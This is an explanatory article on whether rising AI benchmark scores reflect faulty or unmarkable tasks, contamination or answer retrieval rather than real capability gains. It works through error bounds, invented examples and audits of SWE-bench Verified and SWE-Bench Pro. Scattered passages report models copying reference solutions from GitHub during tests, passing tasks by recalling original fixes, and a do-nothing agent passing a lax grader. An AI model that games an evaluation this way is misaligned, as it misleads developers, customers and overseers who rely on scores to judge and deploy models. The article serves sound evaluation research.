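# Can a rise in benchmark scores over a few months reflect unmarkable tasks rather than capability gains?

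## What a benchmark score counts and how a task can be unmarkable

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers to each, and an AI model's score is the percentage of tasks it is marked as passing. Developers use these scores to track progress between models, and customers use them to choose a model. Marks can be wrong, so a score can differ from the percentage of tasks the model actually solved.

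The programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks, and the leading models' pass rate on them rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported an audit of the same tasks and estimated that about 30% of them were broken. This matters because OpenAI had recommended the benchmark to other developers and uses benchmark results to help decide which models are safe to deploy. Whether the broken tasks produced some of the rise depends on whether their faults raise or lower scores, and on whether anything about those tasks, or about how models get past them, changed between the first score and the second. A test that wrongly fails every model lowers both scores, so it can hide part of a gain but can't create one.

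### Two task formats

Coding benchmarks like SWE-bench take their tasks from the history of real software. For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests (changes that programmers had proposed to a shared codebase) from 12 open-source Python projects. They kept merged changes that resolved a reported issue and modified the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after each change and dropped any case where no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

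For each task, the model receives the text of the issue and the codebase as it stood before the fix. It writes a patch, a file listing the lines to change, without seeing the tests. The benchmark's software then applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. The first set failed before the original fix and should now pass. The second, a median of 51 tests per task, passed both before and after the original fix and checks that the patch hasn't broken existing behaviour. A patch gets credit only if it passes every test in both sets, so one bad test can fail a good patch.

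The tests come from the same change that fixed the issue. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, point out that programmers wrote most of them to check one particular fix, without considering others that would work equally well. Two later benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, keep this format. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 after three experts had reviewed each candidate. For SWE-Bench Pro, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, added a list of requirements to each issue and, where relevant, the names of the classes and functions that the tests call, because a valid patch that used other names would fail. The audit still found this problem in the finished benchmark.

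In the exact-answer format, the model gives one final answer to a question, and a program compares it with a stored reference answer. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, works this way. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the model may reason at length and run Python code before it submits a short function that returns its answer, often an integer. A correct answer earns 1 point. A wrong answer earns 0, as does failing to answer within a million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). Nobody marks the reasoning that led to the answer. This makes marking simple, but its accuracy depends on the stored answer and the wording of the question. In June 2026, Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model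 benchmarks and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the marking.

### Kinds of fault and their direction

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a repaired edition of SWE-Bench Pro, sets the standard that a task should pass all work that satisfies its instruction and fail all other work. A task that meets this standard is sound. A task is faulty if its mark can be wrong because of its wording, reference answer, tests or grader. A false rejection is when correct work fails, and a false acceptance is when incorrect or incomplete work passes.

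The examples in the table are invented. The first four use the same coding task, in which a user reports that a calendar program crashes when given 29 February in a non-leap year and asks for it to show an error message instead.

| Fault | Example | Effect on the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Over-strict test | The test passes only the exact message "Invalid date". A patch that shows "2027 has no 29 February" fails. | False rejection |
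| Unstated requirement | The original programmer also made the calendar read dates typed as 2027-03-01, and the hidden tests check for it. The user never asked for this. | False rejection |
| Misleading instruction | The benchmark's makers rewrote the report so that it asks for the event to move to 28 February. The test still looks for an error message. | False rejection of patches that follow the text |
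| Low-coverage test | The tests try 29 February only in 2027. A patch that refuses the date in every year, leap years included, passes. | False acceptance |
| Wrong reference answer | How many primes lie below 30? The stored answer is 9. The correct count is 10. | Both: 10 fails and 9 passes |
| Ambiguous question | How many squares are there on a chessboard? The stored answer is 64. Counting squares of every size gives 204. | No information about whether the work was right |
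| Grader error | The stored answer is 1/2. The grading program fails 0.5. | Usually false rejection |

Over-strict tests and unstated requirements look alike, since in both cases the hidden tests go beyond the task's text. An over-strict test dictates how to do what the user asked for, while an unstated requirement is something the user did not ask for at all. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, called these "narrow" and "wide" tests. OpenAI's later audit of SWE-Bench Pro renamed them "overly strict tests" and "underspecified prompts", respectively. The second change places the fault in the prompt instead of the test. Either view seems defensible, because one can fix the mismatch by changing the prompt or the test. Dan and colleagues added the missing sentence to the instruction and refused on principle to edit a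 test to fit, while Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen the tests.

A task description can leave out details and still be fair, because programmers infer a good deal from the surrounding code and a benchmark can reasonably require models to do the same. To judge whether a description leaves out too much, Aggarwal and Hu imagine competent developers who know the codebase and have read the task, but have seen neither the tests nor the original fix. They ask whether every correct fix these developers might write would pass. On their scale, a test that relies on a standard type of error is fair because a careful reader would expect it, while a test that requires the exact wording of a message usually is not. Many cases will fall in between, and deciding them means judging what competent developers would do.

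Dan and colleagues similarly sort their categories by direction, and they include two faults missing from the table. Some instructions leak the solution, for instance by describing the original patch file by file, which makes the task easier than its makers intended. Sometimes the grading set-up also determines the result regardless of what the patch contains. In one task, a test never ran because the test environment lacked a piece of software, and the grader counted the skipped test as a failure.

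Exact-answer benchmarks have a similar problem. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports graders that did not match "15.0" with "15", or "3 PM" with "15:00". One grader took the last number in a response as the answer, even when the model had ended by restating a condition from the question. Filtering for hard questions may make such errors more common in a benchmark. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) discarded exact-match questions if a model got them right. It warned reviewers that exact matching sometimes marked correct answers wrong, and asked them to check that the model really had been wrong. Without that check, a question with a faulty grader can pass the filter as a hard question.

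Graders can also pass responses that should fail. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) warn that a program that only checks whether a response contains the right answer will pass a response that lists every possible answer. They also ran a do-nothing agent on τ-bench, where AI agents handle requests such as changing an airline ticket. Some requests are impossible by design, and the agent is supposed to refuse them. The grader accepted an empty response as a refusal, and the do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks.

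A faulty task may still have a right answer. Somebody can correct the count of primes or loosen the calendar test, then mark the old answers again. The chessboard question is ambiguous, so a pass shows only that the solver read it as the author did, and a fail may mean either a miscount or a correct count of something else. A task is unmarkable in this strict sense if, as written, no mark can show whether the work was right. Questions that contradict themselves or leave out something essential are also unmarkable. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) lists tasks that lack the information needed for a unique solution, and separately tasks that nobody could solve from the text provided. Without some threshold for missing information, every terse question would count. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) uses a sensible one. It treats a missing assumption as a benchmark error only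 when the answer depends on it and a reader cannot infer it unambiguously. The audit figures of 30% and 42% cover faulty tasks of every kind, so neither is an estimate of how many tasks are unmarkable in the strict sense.

An ambiguous task causes marking errors only when its tests accept one reasonable reading and reject another. *TestJack* (2026), which audits coding benchmarks, describes two tasks whose instructions each have two coherent readings. The official tests passed every solution in the audit, but a new test that required the reading used in the reference solution (the code that the benchmark's makers treat as correct) failed all of them. Adding tests is the obvious way to fix low coverage, but on a vaguely worded task it can lead a benchmark to reject valid solutions that it previously accepted.

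### Capability gain, contamination and answer retrieval

People want a rising score to be evidence of a capability gain, meaning a higher chance that the model will succeed at new, soundly marked tasks of the same kind. The statistics behind this idea come from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool. The benchmark score estimates the model's underlying skill, which is its average score over the whole pool. For a score *s* on *n* independent pass-or-fail tasks, the standard error of the estimate is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*).

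With 731 tasks, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points at a score of 23.3% and 1.5 points at 80.3%, so chance in the selection of tasks cannot explain a rise of 57 points. The true error is probably larger, because the tasks come from only 11 codebases and tasks from the same codebase resemble each other. But even if it were three times larger, as Miller found on a reading test with related questions, it would still be far too small to explain the rise. The formula does not account for faulty tasks, because it treats every mark as correct. Doubling the number of tasks while keeping the same proportion of faulty ones would make the score more precise but would not remove the bias those tasks cause.

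The words "of the same kind" limit the claim to similar tasks. Bean and colleagues define construct validity as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the ability in question. Here, that depends on how well repairing open-source code represents software engineering in general. A benchmark with no faulty tasks could still have low construct validity.

The word "new" excludes memory and lookup. Contamination is exposure to a benchmark's tasks or solutions during training, which OpenAI compares to giving students an exam's questions and answers beforehand. Answer retrieval is when a model finds the published solution during the test instead of working it out. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "contamination" for retrieval too. It studied AI agents that search the web while answering medical questions, and estimated that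 what the agents found inflated their scores by up to 4%.

It is better to distinguish retrieving a solution during the test from having learned it in training, because the remedies differ. Cutting off the network stops retrieval, but nothing done at test time removes what a model learned in training. Dan and colleagues report that a leading model passed 351 SWE-Bench Pro tasks on which it had copied the reference solution word for word from the code-hosting site GitHub. With GitHub blocked, it still passed 237 of them. The copying therefore inflated the score, but by much less than the number of copied solutions would suggest.

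Even a sound task is open to contamination and retrieval once its solution is public, but they may matter most when the task is already faulty. A model that has seen the original fix to the calendar program can produce the required message, "Invalid date", and pass a test that an equally good programmer who hasn't seen the fix would fail.

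## How much of a rise faulty tasks can account for

The number of faulty tasks in a benchmark limits how many points they can add to a rise in its score.

### Splitting the score

Let *b* be the faulty share of a benchmark, *p* a model's pass rate on the sound tasks and *q* its pass rate on the faulty ones. The score is then

*S* = (1 − *b*)*p* + *bq*

and, as long as the tasks stay the same, the change between two scores is

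Δ*S* = (1 − *b*)Δ*p* + *b*Δ*q*

where Δ means the later value minus the earlier one. These equations only sort the passes into two piles, so they hold for any benchmark and whatever the reason for the passes. Only the first term, the change on sound tasks, can be evidence of a capability gain.

Aggarwal and Hu had two language models look for tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose tests would reject some reasonable, correct fix, and both models flagged 23% of the 500 tasks. The 30 best submissions passed an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. Their average score on the whole benchmark was therefore about 75%, with about 7 points coming from the flagged tasks. A model with that score could gain about 16 more points by learning to pass all the flagged tasks, without getting any better at the other tasks.

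A model can do the faulty tasks well and still have a low *q*. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrected questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions across many academic subjects. On the questions whose wording or reference answer was changed, seven models scored between 8% and 20% before the correction and between 43% and 52% after it. Their original scores had not shown most of what they could do on these questions. *q* also differed a good deal between models, so two models with the same *p* could have had different scores.

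### An invented benchmark

Faulty tasks can be divided into rejecting tasks, which cause false rejections, and accepting tasks, which cause false acceptances. A task with a wrong reference answer counts as rejecting here because correct work fails it. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, of which 70 are sound, 20 are rejecting and 10 are accepting. For simplicity, the example assumes that correct work always fails the rejecting tasks unless the model knows or guesses what the tests require, and that any serious attempt passes the accepting ones.

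| Model | Sound tasks passed (of 70) | Rejecting tasks passed (of 20) | Accepting tasks passed (of 10) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28 | 0 | 10 | 38% |
| Better at the work | 42 | 0 | 10 | 52% |
| No better, but passes half the rejecting tasks | 28 | 10 | 10 | 48% |
| Both changes | 42 | 10 | 10 | 62% |

In the second row, *p* has risen from 40% to 60%, but the score has risen by only 14 points. Suppose the model improved equally on all kinds of task, so that it now does 60 of the 100 correctly instead of 40. Of the 20 extra tasks it does correctly, 14 are sound and earn a pass. Another 4 are rejecting tasks, so its correct work fails. The last 2 are accepting tasks, where the starting model's poor attempts had already passed.

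Medical screening has the same problem when doctors use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) builds on it for cases where a language model does the marking. The correction uses a test's sensitivity, here the share of correct work that passes, and its specificity, the share of incorrect work that fails. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the observed rate is

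(sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

In the invented benchmark, sensitivity is 80%, because correct work passes on all but the 20 rejecting tasks, and specificity is 90%, because incorrect work passes only on the 10 accepting ones. The multiplier is therefore 0.7, so a true gain of 20 points is measured as 14. Since the multiplier can't exceed 1, marking errors at constant rates can shrink a difference between two models but can't enlarge it.

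The formula can also be run backwards. Subtracting 0.10 from the second model's score of 0.52 and dividing by 0.7 gives 0.60, the correct figure. However, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the same error rates can be used for several models only if the grader makes errors equally often on all of them. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) describes a case where that assumption would have been misleading. An automatic grader put two experimental conditions 11.3 points apart, and correcting each condition with its own error rates reduced the gap to 3.2 points. A shared correction could only have widened the gap, so the estimated error rates must have differed between the conditions. The corrected gap was still very uncertain, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7 points.

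The third row of the table shows the opposite case. The model has not improved on the sound tasks, but it now passes half of the rejecting ones, perhaps because it has seen the original fixes, and this raises its score by 10 points. In the fourth row, the model improves on both kinds of task. Its score rises by 24 points, which is more than the true gain of 20, although most of the rise is real.

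### A limit from the totals alone

People who read a leaderboard usually see only the totals. They can still work out the most that the faulty tasks could have contributed. In the worst case, the earlier model passed none of the faulty tasks and the later one passed all of them. Then Δ*q* is 1 and the faulty tasks supply exactly *b* of the rise. They can never supply more, so

Δ*p* ≥ (Δ*S* − *b*)/(1 − *b*)

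For example, if a score on the invented benchmark rose from 38% to 75%, at least 7 of the 37 extra passes must have come from the 70 sound tasks, so *p* must have risen by at least 10 points.

*Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (Horowitz and Manski, 1992) proves a general result that implies the same bound. If at most a share λ of the observations are erroneous and the observed rate is *Q*, the rate among the error-free observations lies between (*Q* − λ)/(1 − λ) and *Q*/(1 − λ), cut off at 0 and 1, and this range can't be narrowed without more information. The bound on Δ*p* comes from using the highest possible *p* for the earlier score and the lowest possible *p* for the later one.

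The worst case is possible only if the earlier score is at most 1 − *b*, so that all the earlier passes could have been on sound tasks, and the later score is at least *b*, so that the later passes could include every faulty task. Any rise larger than *b* meets both conditions, because scores can't go below 0 or above 100%.

When the rise is smaller than *b*, the right-hand side is negative and the totals alone cannot prove a gain. This applies to the rise from 74.9% to 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified if *b* is anywhere near 23%, while the 57-point rise on SWE-Bench Pro is far larger than that benchmark's faulty share of about 30%. Failing to prove a gain is only weak evidence that there was none. The second model in the table improved by 20 points, but its score rose by only 14, less than half the rise needed to prove a gain from totals.

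A little more information can tighten the bound a lot because the worst case is so extreme. If the starting model is known to have passed 10 of the 30 faulty tasks, those tasks can add at most 20 points to the overall score. A rise from 38% to 75% would then mean that the pass rate on the sound tasks rose by at least 24 points. Anyone with a full list of which tasks are faulty and which tasks each model passed can calculate *p* directly instead of bounding it.

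Horowitz and Manski also bound the share of all tasks, including the faulty ones, that a model really solved, but this bound is weaker. The true rate may be as much as λ above or below the observed one, so a rise must exceed 2*b* to prove that the model solved more tasks. That threshold allows for the odd case in which the grader fails correct work on every faulty task the first time and passes incorrect work on every one of them the second time. The solve rate on the sound tasks is the better one to estimate, both because its bound is tighter and because a strictly unmarkable task has no true mark to recover.

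The bound concerns pass rates and does not show how the model passed. A proven rise in *p* rules out faulty tasks as the whole explanation, but contamination or answer retrieval could still explain it, since both can affect sound tasks too.

### The score ceiling

The score ceiling is the highest score a solver can get if it does every task correctly but has no outside knowledge of the answers or tests. If *r* is the share of rejecting tasks, and correct work never passes them by luck, the ceiling is 1 − *r*. On the invented benchmark, it is 80%. The accepting tasks don't lower the ceiling because they pass correct work as well as incorrect work.

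A model that scores above the ceiling must be passing some rejecting tasks. If it scores 85%, at least 5 of its passes must be on rejecting tasks, because the benchmark has only 80 other tasks. The real number is probably higher. A model that passes 63 of the 70 sound tasks and all 10 accepting ones has 73 passes, so it would need to pass 12 rejecting tasks to reach 85%.

A solver can exceed the ceiling of 1 − *r* by luck. Suppose a test requires a list in one particular order when the task allows four, and a good programmer is equally likely to choose any of them. One correct patch in four will pass. If all 20 rejecting tasks were like this, a perfect solver would average 85% rather than 80%. Interpreting a score slightly above 1 − *r* therefore requires knowing how often correct work passes the rejecting tasks anyway.

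A score below the ceiling can still include points from faulty tasks. In its February audit, OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). If correct work failed all 82, the ceiling would be about 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. Yet GPT-5.2 had passed 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible, which added about 6 points to its score. These passes weren't apparent from the total because the model failed enough other tasks to stay below the ceiling.

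### What can change the pass rate on faulty tasks

Contamination raises *q* when a model remembers details of the original fix that the tests check for. OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to succeed on tasks they had seen in training, and attributed this to their having the extra information needed to pass underspecified tests. Looking up the answer also raises *q*. When Dan and colleagues left the network open, 32 of Claude Opus 5's 642 runs contacted code-hosting sites, and 25 of those runs downloaded the task's own codebase. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

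Developers can also tune a model too closely to a benchmark without training on its answers. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) looked for wrong reference answers in seven benchmarks by finding questions on which stronger models agreed less with the reference answer. Land and Bikel then checked which models agreed with these apparent errors. One reward model, a type of model that scores other models' responses, chose the wrong reference answer 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Contamination could explain this, but so could training data or model selection adapted to the benchmark, and Land and Bikel acknowledge that the responses alone can't distinguish the two.

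Weak tests are different because a model may start to pass them just by making better attempts. In one SWE-Bench Pro task that Dan and colleagues discarded, the tests covered only the error paths of a new cache, a store for data that a program expects to need again. A patch could pass with a read function that always reported failure and a write function that did nothing. An early model might break the codebase and fail even this test, while a later one writes something tidy but incomplete and passes. *q* then rises although neither model has done the task. The screening formula assumes constant error rates, which would not hold here because incorrect work has become more likely to pass.

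False acceptance also varies between systems of similar strength. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) used results from strengthened tests on the 30 leading SWE-bench Verified entries. The new tests rejected 17.7% of the median entry's passing patches, with a range from 10.8% to 23.2%. Two entries that both scored 78% but were at opposite ends of this range would end up almost 10 points apart. Most entries were much closer together. After allowing for chance, Dong and colleagues put the spread at about 2 points, which is still more than the 0.2 to 0.4 points that typically separate neighbours on the leaderboard. Differences of this size could easily produce a small lead, but not a rise of tens of points.

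The hardest case to classify is a model that gets better at guessing what the tests require. When it can infer this from the surrounding code, guessing well is plainly a skill, and the model should do better on new projects too. For its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI gave its investigating agents access to each codebase so that they could separate ambiguity that nearby code resolves from requirements nobody could infer. A convention that a competent developer would infer is not a fault under the definition of a sound task, so this improvement should mostly appear in *p*.

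The remaining possibility is guessing between equally correct choices. Aggarwal and Hu describe a task in Django, a Python framework for building websites, where a date field crashed when someone entered a very large year. According to the issue, the fix only has to stop the crash. The hidden test requires the exact text "0-0-0", although Django already handles other invalid dates by returning what the user typed. A programmer who followed the project's existing practice would fail. It is hard to see what useful skill a model has gained if it starts to pass this task.

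Other tasks are less clear, such as four that the two judges in the same study flagged but that human reviewers had considered fine and at least 90% of the leading submissions passed. The tests demanded one particular choice, such as an exact error message or a fixed order for a list, and nearly all the submissions made it. Perhaps the choice was more natural than the judges' flags suggest, or perhaps models share habits learned from the same public code. A reasonable test is whether the improvement carries over to unfamiliar codebases. If it does, it is a capability, though a narrower one than the ability to fix software. If it appears only on projects whose later versions the model could have seen, it is probably memory.

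### Chance, and what must stay the same

The split between *p* and *q* is exact for the tasks in a benchmark, but a claim about new tasks also has to allow for sampling error. On SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 tasks, the standard error is about 1.5 points at a score near 80%. It is much larger on small benchmarks. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) has 43 problems, but scores normally rest on 41 because two are public. A model that solves 32 of the 41 scores 78%, with a standard error of about 6.5 points.

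The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side, would run from about 65% to 91%. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses the approximation behind that interval when there are more than 100 questions, so 41 questions are too few to rely on it. The Wilson interval, which Dan and colleagues use for their own scores, is more reliable for small samples and runs from roughly 63% to 88%.

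The uncertainty in a rise depends on the standard errors of both scores. Miller combines them as √(SE₁² + SE₂²) when treating the two sets of results as unrelated. For two scores near 78% on 41 problems, the combined standard error is about 9 points, so a rise would have to be around 18 points to clearly exceed chance. For scores near 80% on 731 tasks, a rise of about 4 points would be enough. Comparing the models task by task is more precise, since models tend to fail the same tasks. If their results had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error on the 41 problems would fall from 9 points to 6.5.

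The bound also assumes that *b* is known. Overestimating *b* is safe, because Horowitz and Manski need only an upper limit on the share of errors, but underestimating it is not. The rise from 38% to 75% is 37 points, which proves a gain if 30% of the tasks are faulty but not if 40% are. When there is a range of estimates, the highest is therefore the safest to use.

Another assumption is that both runs used the same harness (the software and budget with which the model runs). If the later run had more time or better tools, *p* may have risen without any change in the model. The bound on the pass rate would still be correct, but part of the rise would be due to the harness.

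The tasks must also stay the same. Suppose the makers of the invented benchmark repaired all 20 rejecting tasks. The starting model would do 8 of them correctly, at its usual rate of 40%, and its score would rise from 38% to 46% with no change in the model. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 Epoch found faults in two problems, each worth about 2 points. One fault was in the grader, so Epoch could mark the old answers again. The other was in the problem statement, so Epoch had to re-run every model that had scored over 10%. It then adjusted the earlier scores. Its June update corrected another 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, so scores from before and after the update come from different tests, and the formula for Δ*S* does not apply to the difference between them.

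## Tests that reject correct work, and models that remember what the tests want

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified to remove faulty tasks from the original SWE-bench. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes one such task, in which a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn noticed that a function ignored its `copy` setting and asked whether they had missed something. A patch passes only if the function gives a deprecation warning (a notice that a feature will disappear in a later version) with the exact wording that the programmers agreed on in a discussion models can't see. Because of tasks like this, OpenAI believed SWE-bench was underestimating what models could do.

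### How OpenAI chose the 500 tasks

OpenAI had 93 developers with Python experience review 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. Three of them separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the description left out too much and whether the tests would fail valid solutions. They could also report any other serious problem. OpenAI discarded a task if any reviewer gave it a 2 or 3 on either question or reported such a problem. OpenAI probably discarded some good tasks this way, but accepted that in return for more confidence in the ones it kept.

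The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. In all, the rule removed 68.3% of the tasks and left about 540. OpenAI chose 500 of these, keeping as many as possible that would take a developer more than an hour and picking the rest at random.

GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. Easier tasks may explain part of the increase, but scores were also higher when OpenAI compared tasks that the reviewers expected to take about equally long. We would expect this if faulty tasks had lowered scores at every level of difficulty.

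### What the 2026 audit found

By February 2026, progress on the benchmark had slowed. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. It picked 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported.

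The engineers judged 82 tasks (59.4%) seriously faulty. About 49 (35.5%) had tests that were too strict, 26 (18.8%) had unstated requirements, and 7 (5.1%) had other faults.

One of the over-strict tests is in pylint-4551. Pylint is a program that checks Python code, and it includes a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user asked for the diagrams to show type hints, the notes in which programmers record what kind of value a variable holds. The original fix put part of this work in a new function called `get_annotation`, which the test file imports by name but the task description never mentions. If a patch uses any other name, or does the work without a separate function, Python stops with an import error before running any test in the file, so a patch can fail even if it draws the diagrams correctly.

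The tests for sympy-18199 check for fixes that the task description doesn't mention. SymPy is an algebra library, and its function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers *x* such that *x*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. The description covers only a user's report that the function misses the answer 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*, for example when *n* is 5, *a* is 17 × 17 and *p* is 17. The original change fixed this bug and two other issues, and also made the function work when *p* is not prime. The tests cover all three issues, and OpenAI often saw models fix the described bug correctly and then fail the tests for the other two.

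Both tasks had passed the 2024 review, in which a single serious objection was enough to discard a task. The reviewers may not have known the codebases, and someone new to pylint could easily assume that `get_annotation` already existed.

### How a model can pass anyway

Passing these tasks honestly is possible but unlikely. OpenAI concedes that some models "might intuit" the function name in the pylint task. The name follows a pattern, since the same line of the test file also imports a function called `get_visibility`. In the SymPy task, an unusually thorough programmer might decide to make the function work for all values of *p* without being asked.

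A model that has seen the original fix can pass the tests without guessing at unstated requirements. In django-14725, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. In its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, GPT-5.2 wrote that Django had added `edit_only` in version 4.1 or 4.2 (it was 4.1) and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

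According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 knew about the parameter from Django's release notes. This makes contamination hard to prevent, because a model trained without any copy of SWE-bench would still learn about `edit_only` from ordinary documentation. The same knowledge is useful to anyone who writes software with Django 4.1.

OpenAI gave this case as an example of the contamination it suspected behind GPT-5.2's 31 passes on near-impossible tasks.

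### The contamination probe

OpenAI used GPT-5 to test whether GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview had memorized the benchmark. GPT-5 received each task's identifier, description, reference solution and tests, then had 15 turns to get the model being tested to produce details of the task. It could change its approach after each reply and write the opening words of the other model's answer.

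After every turn, a judge model assessed how much new information about the task had appeared and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 had the solution and could have revealed it in its questions, so a second judge checked the cases rated "strong" for such leaks. OpenAI's staff also reviewed the published examples.

All three models reproduced the reference solution or exact details of the task description for some tasks. The published examples vary in how much they prove:

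- GPT-5.2 received a fragment of a description saying that Django shouldn't query its database when the username is missing. It produced the exact condition from the original fix, which also covers a missing password. The fragment had not mentioned passwords, so this looks like memory of the fix.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code that a fix to the astronomy library Astropy had removed. Those lines were in the codebase before the fix, so any solver who opened the file would see them. Remembering them shows familiarity with Astropy but gives away little about the solution.
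- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task identifier and gave details of the description, the corrected code and the exact line numbers. The fix swaps one symbol for another in two places, so many programmers would write the same code. The line numbers are much better evidence of memory.

The probe shows that these models remembered parts of the benchmark, but OpenAI did not publish how many tasks were affected. It also chose models that don't reason at length before answering, and acknowledged that the models probably differ considerably in capability. A model that reveals a detail after 15 turns of questioning might not recall it while working on the task. The django-14725 case is stronger evidence of such recall, because GPT-5.2 mentioned `edit_only` unprompted while solving the task.

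### Six points in six months

If correct work fails the tests for all 82 faulty tasks (16.4% of the benchmark), a model can score at most 83.6% by solving tasks correctly. A model at 80.9% could then gain only 2.7 more points that way, which could explain why progress had slowed.

The six-month rise of 6 points is about 30 tasks, so extra passes on the 82 faulty tasks could account for all of it. The two scores are even compatible with a fall of about 12 points in the pass rate on the other 418 tasks. They are equally compatible with no change on the faulty tasks, in which case the pass rate on the other 418 rose by about 7 points.

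These 30 tasks are the difference between two scores, so they are not directly comparable to the 31 near-impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 passed, which are one model's total. If the earlier model had already passed 25 of the 31, only 6 of those passes would be new, and they would account for 1.2 points of the rise. OpenAI does not report how earlier models did on the 31. It also does not state whether all 31 are among the 82, although its description of them makes this likely.

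The timing also makes contamination a less obvious explanation for the rise. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, point out that half of the benchmark's issues date from 2020 or earlier and that nearly half come from Django. They think it is safe to assume that all current models have trained on these codebases. If so, the models at both ends of the six months had probably seen many of the fixes. Memory could then explain the rise only if the later models remembered more of the fixes or made better use of what they remembered. This is plausible, but OpenAI's evidence doesn't establish it.

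A change of harness could also produce a rise of this size. Brand and Denain report that a custom harness raised Claude 3.7's score from 62.3% to 70.2%, a larger gain than the whole six-month rise. Developers have not always used the same tasks either. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the group's results page for the benchmark, notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks, while later Anthropic releases used all 500. This probably matters less, because Epoch AI found that leaving out 16 tasks changed GPT-5 Mini's score by only 0.1 points.

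Chance alone is a less likely explanation, because the rise is more than twice its standard error, which is about 2.6 points by Miller's formula for unrelated results.

The figure of 82 is also a minimum, because OpenAI did not audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently. Some of those tasks may have tests that accept incomplete work. An audit of failures can't find such tests, so someone has to examine patches that passed, as METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) did with help from the codebases' maintainers.

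OpenAI concluded that score gains on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real-world ability and increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark in training. The audit doesn't establish this, and it leaves open whether the models improved. That uncertainty is reason enough to stop using the benchmark to compare leading models.

### How many tasks are faulty

Independent estimates of the faulty share differ, which affects the calculations. Brand and Denain, writing for Epoch AI eight months before OpenAI's audit, found 85 tasks that none of the five best submissions at the time had passed. They checked 40 of these by hand and judged 14 invalid. They then applied that rate to the rest of the unsolved tasks, and next to tasks that only one or two submissions had passed, and estimated that between 5% and 10% of the benchmark was faulty.

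Faulty tasks could account for the whole 6-point rise if they make up 10% of the benchmark, but not if they make up 5%, in which case the pass rate on the sound tasks must have risen by at least 1 point. OpenAI's figure of 16.4% seems more reliable as a minimum, since it rests on 138 tasks instead of 40 and on at least six reviewers per task. Aggarwal and Hu's two language-model judges flagged 23%. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed", although its page still cites the estimate of 5–10%.

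### What other studies say about memory

According to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), Liang and colleagues found in 2025 that models could name the correct file path up to 76% of the time for files in the benchmark, compared with up to 53% for files outside it. The gap suggests that models remember some of the benchmark, but the 53% suggests that they can often guess a path, so naming the right file is weak evidence of memory by itself.

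Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, looked for more specific memories. They revealed each task description to a model piece by piece, without the code, while human experts checked whether its replies contained details it had not yet received. For every model, they found clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks. That includes cases where the model named the right file or described the logic of the fix, both of which it might have worked out from the description. The replies contained actual details of the patch or tests on more than 18% of the tasks.

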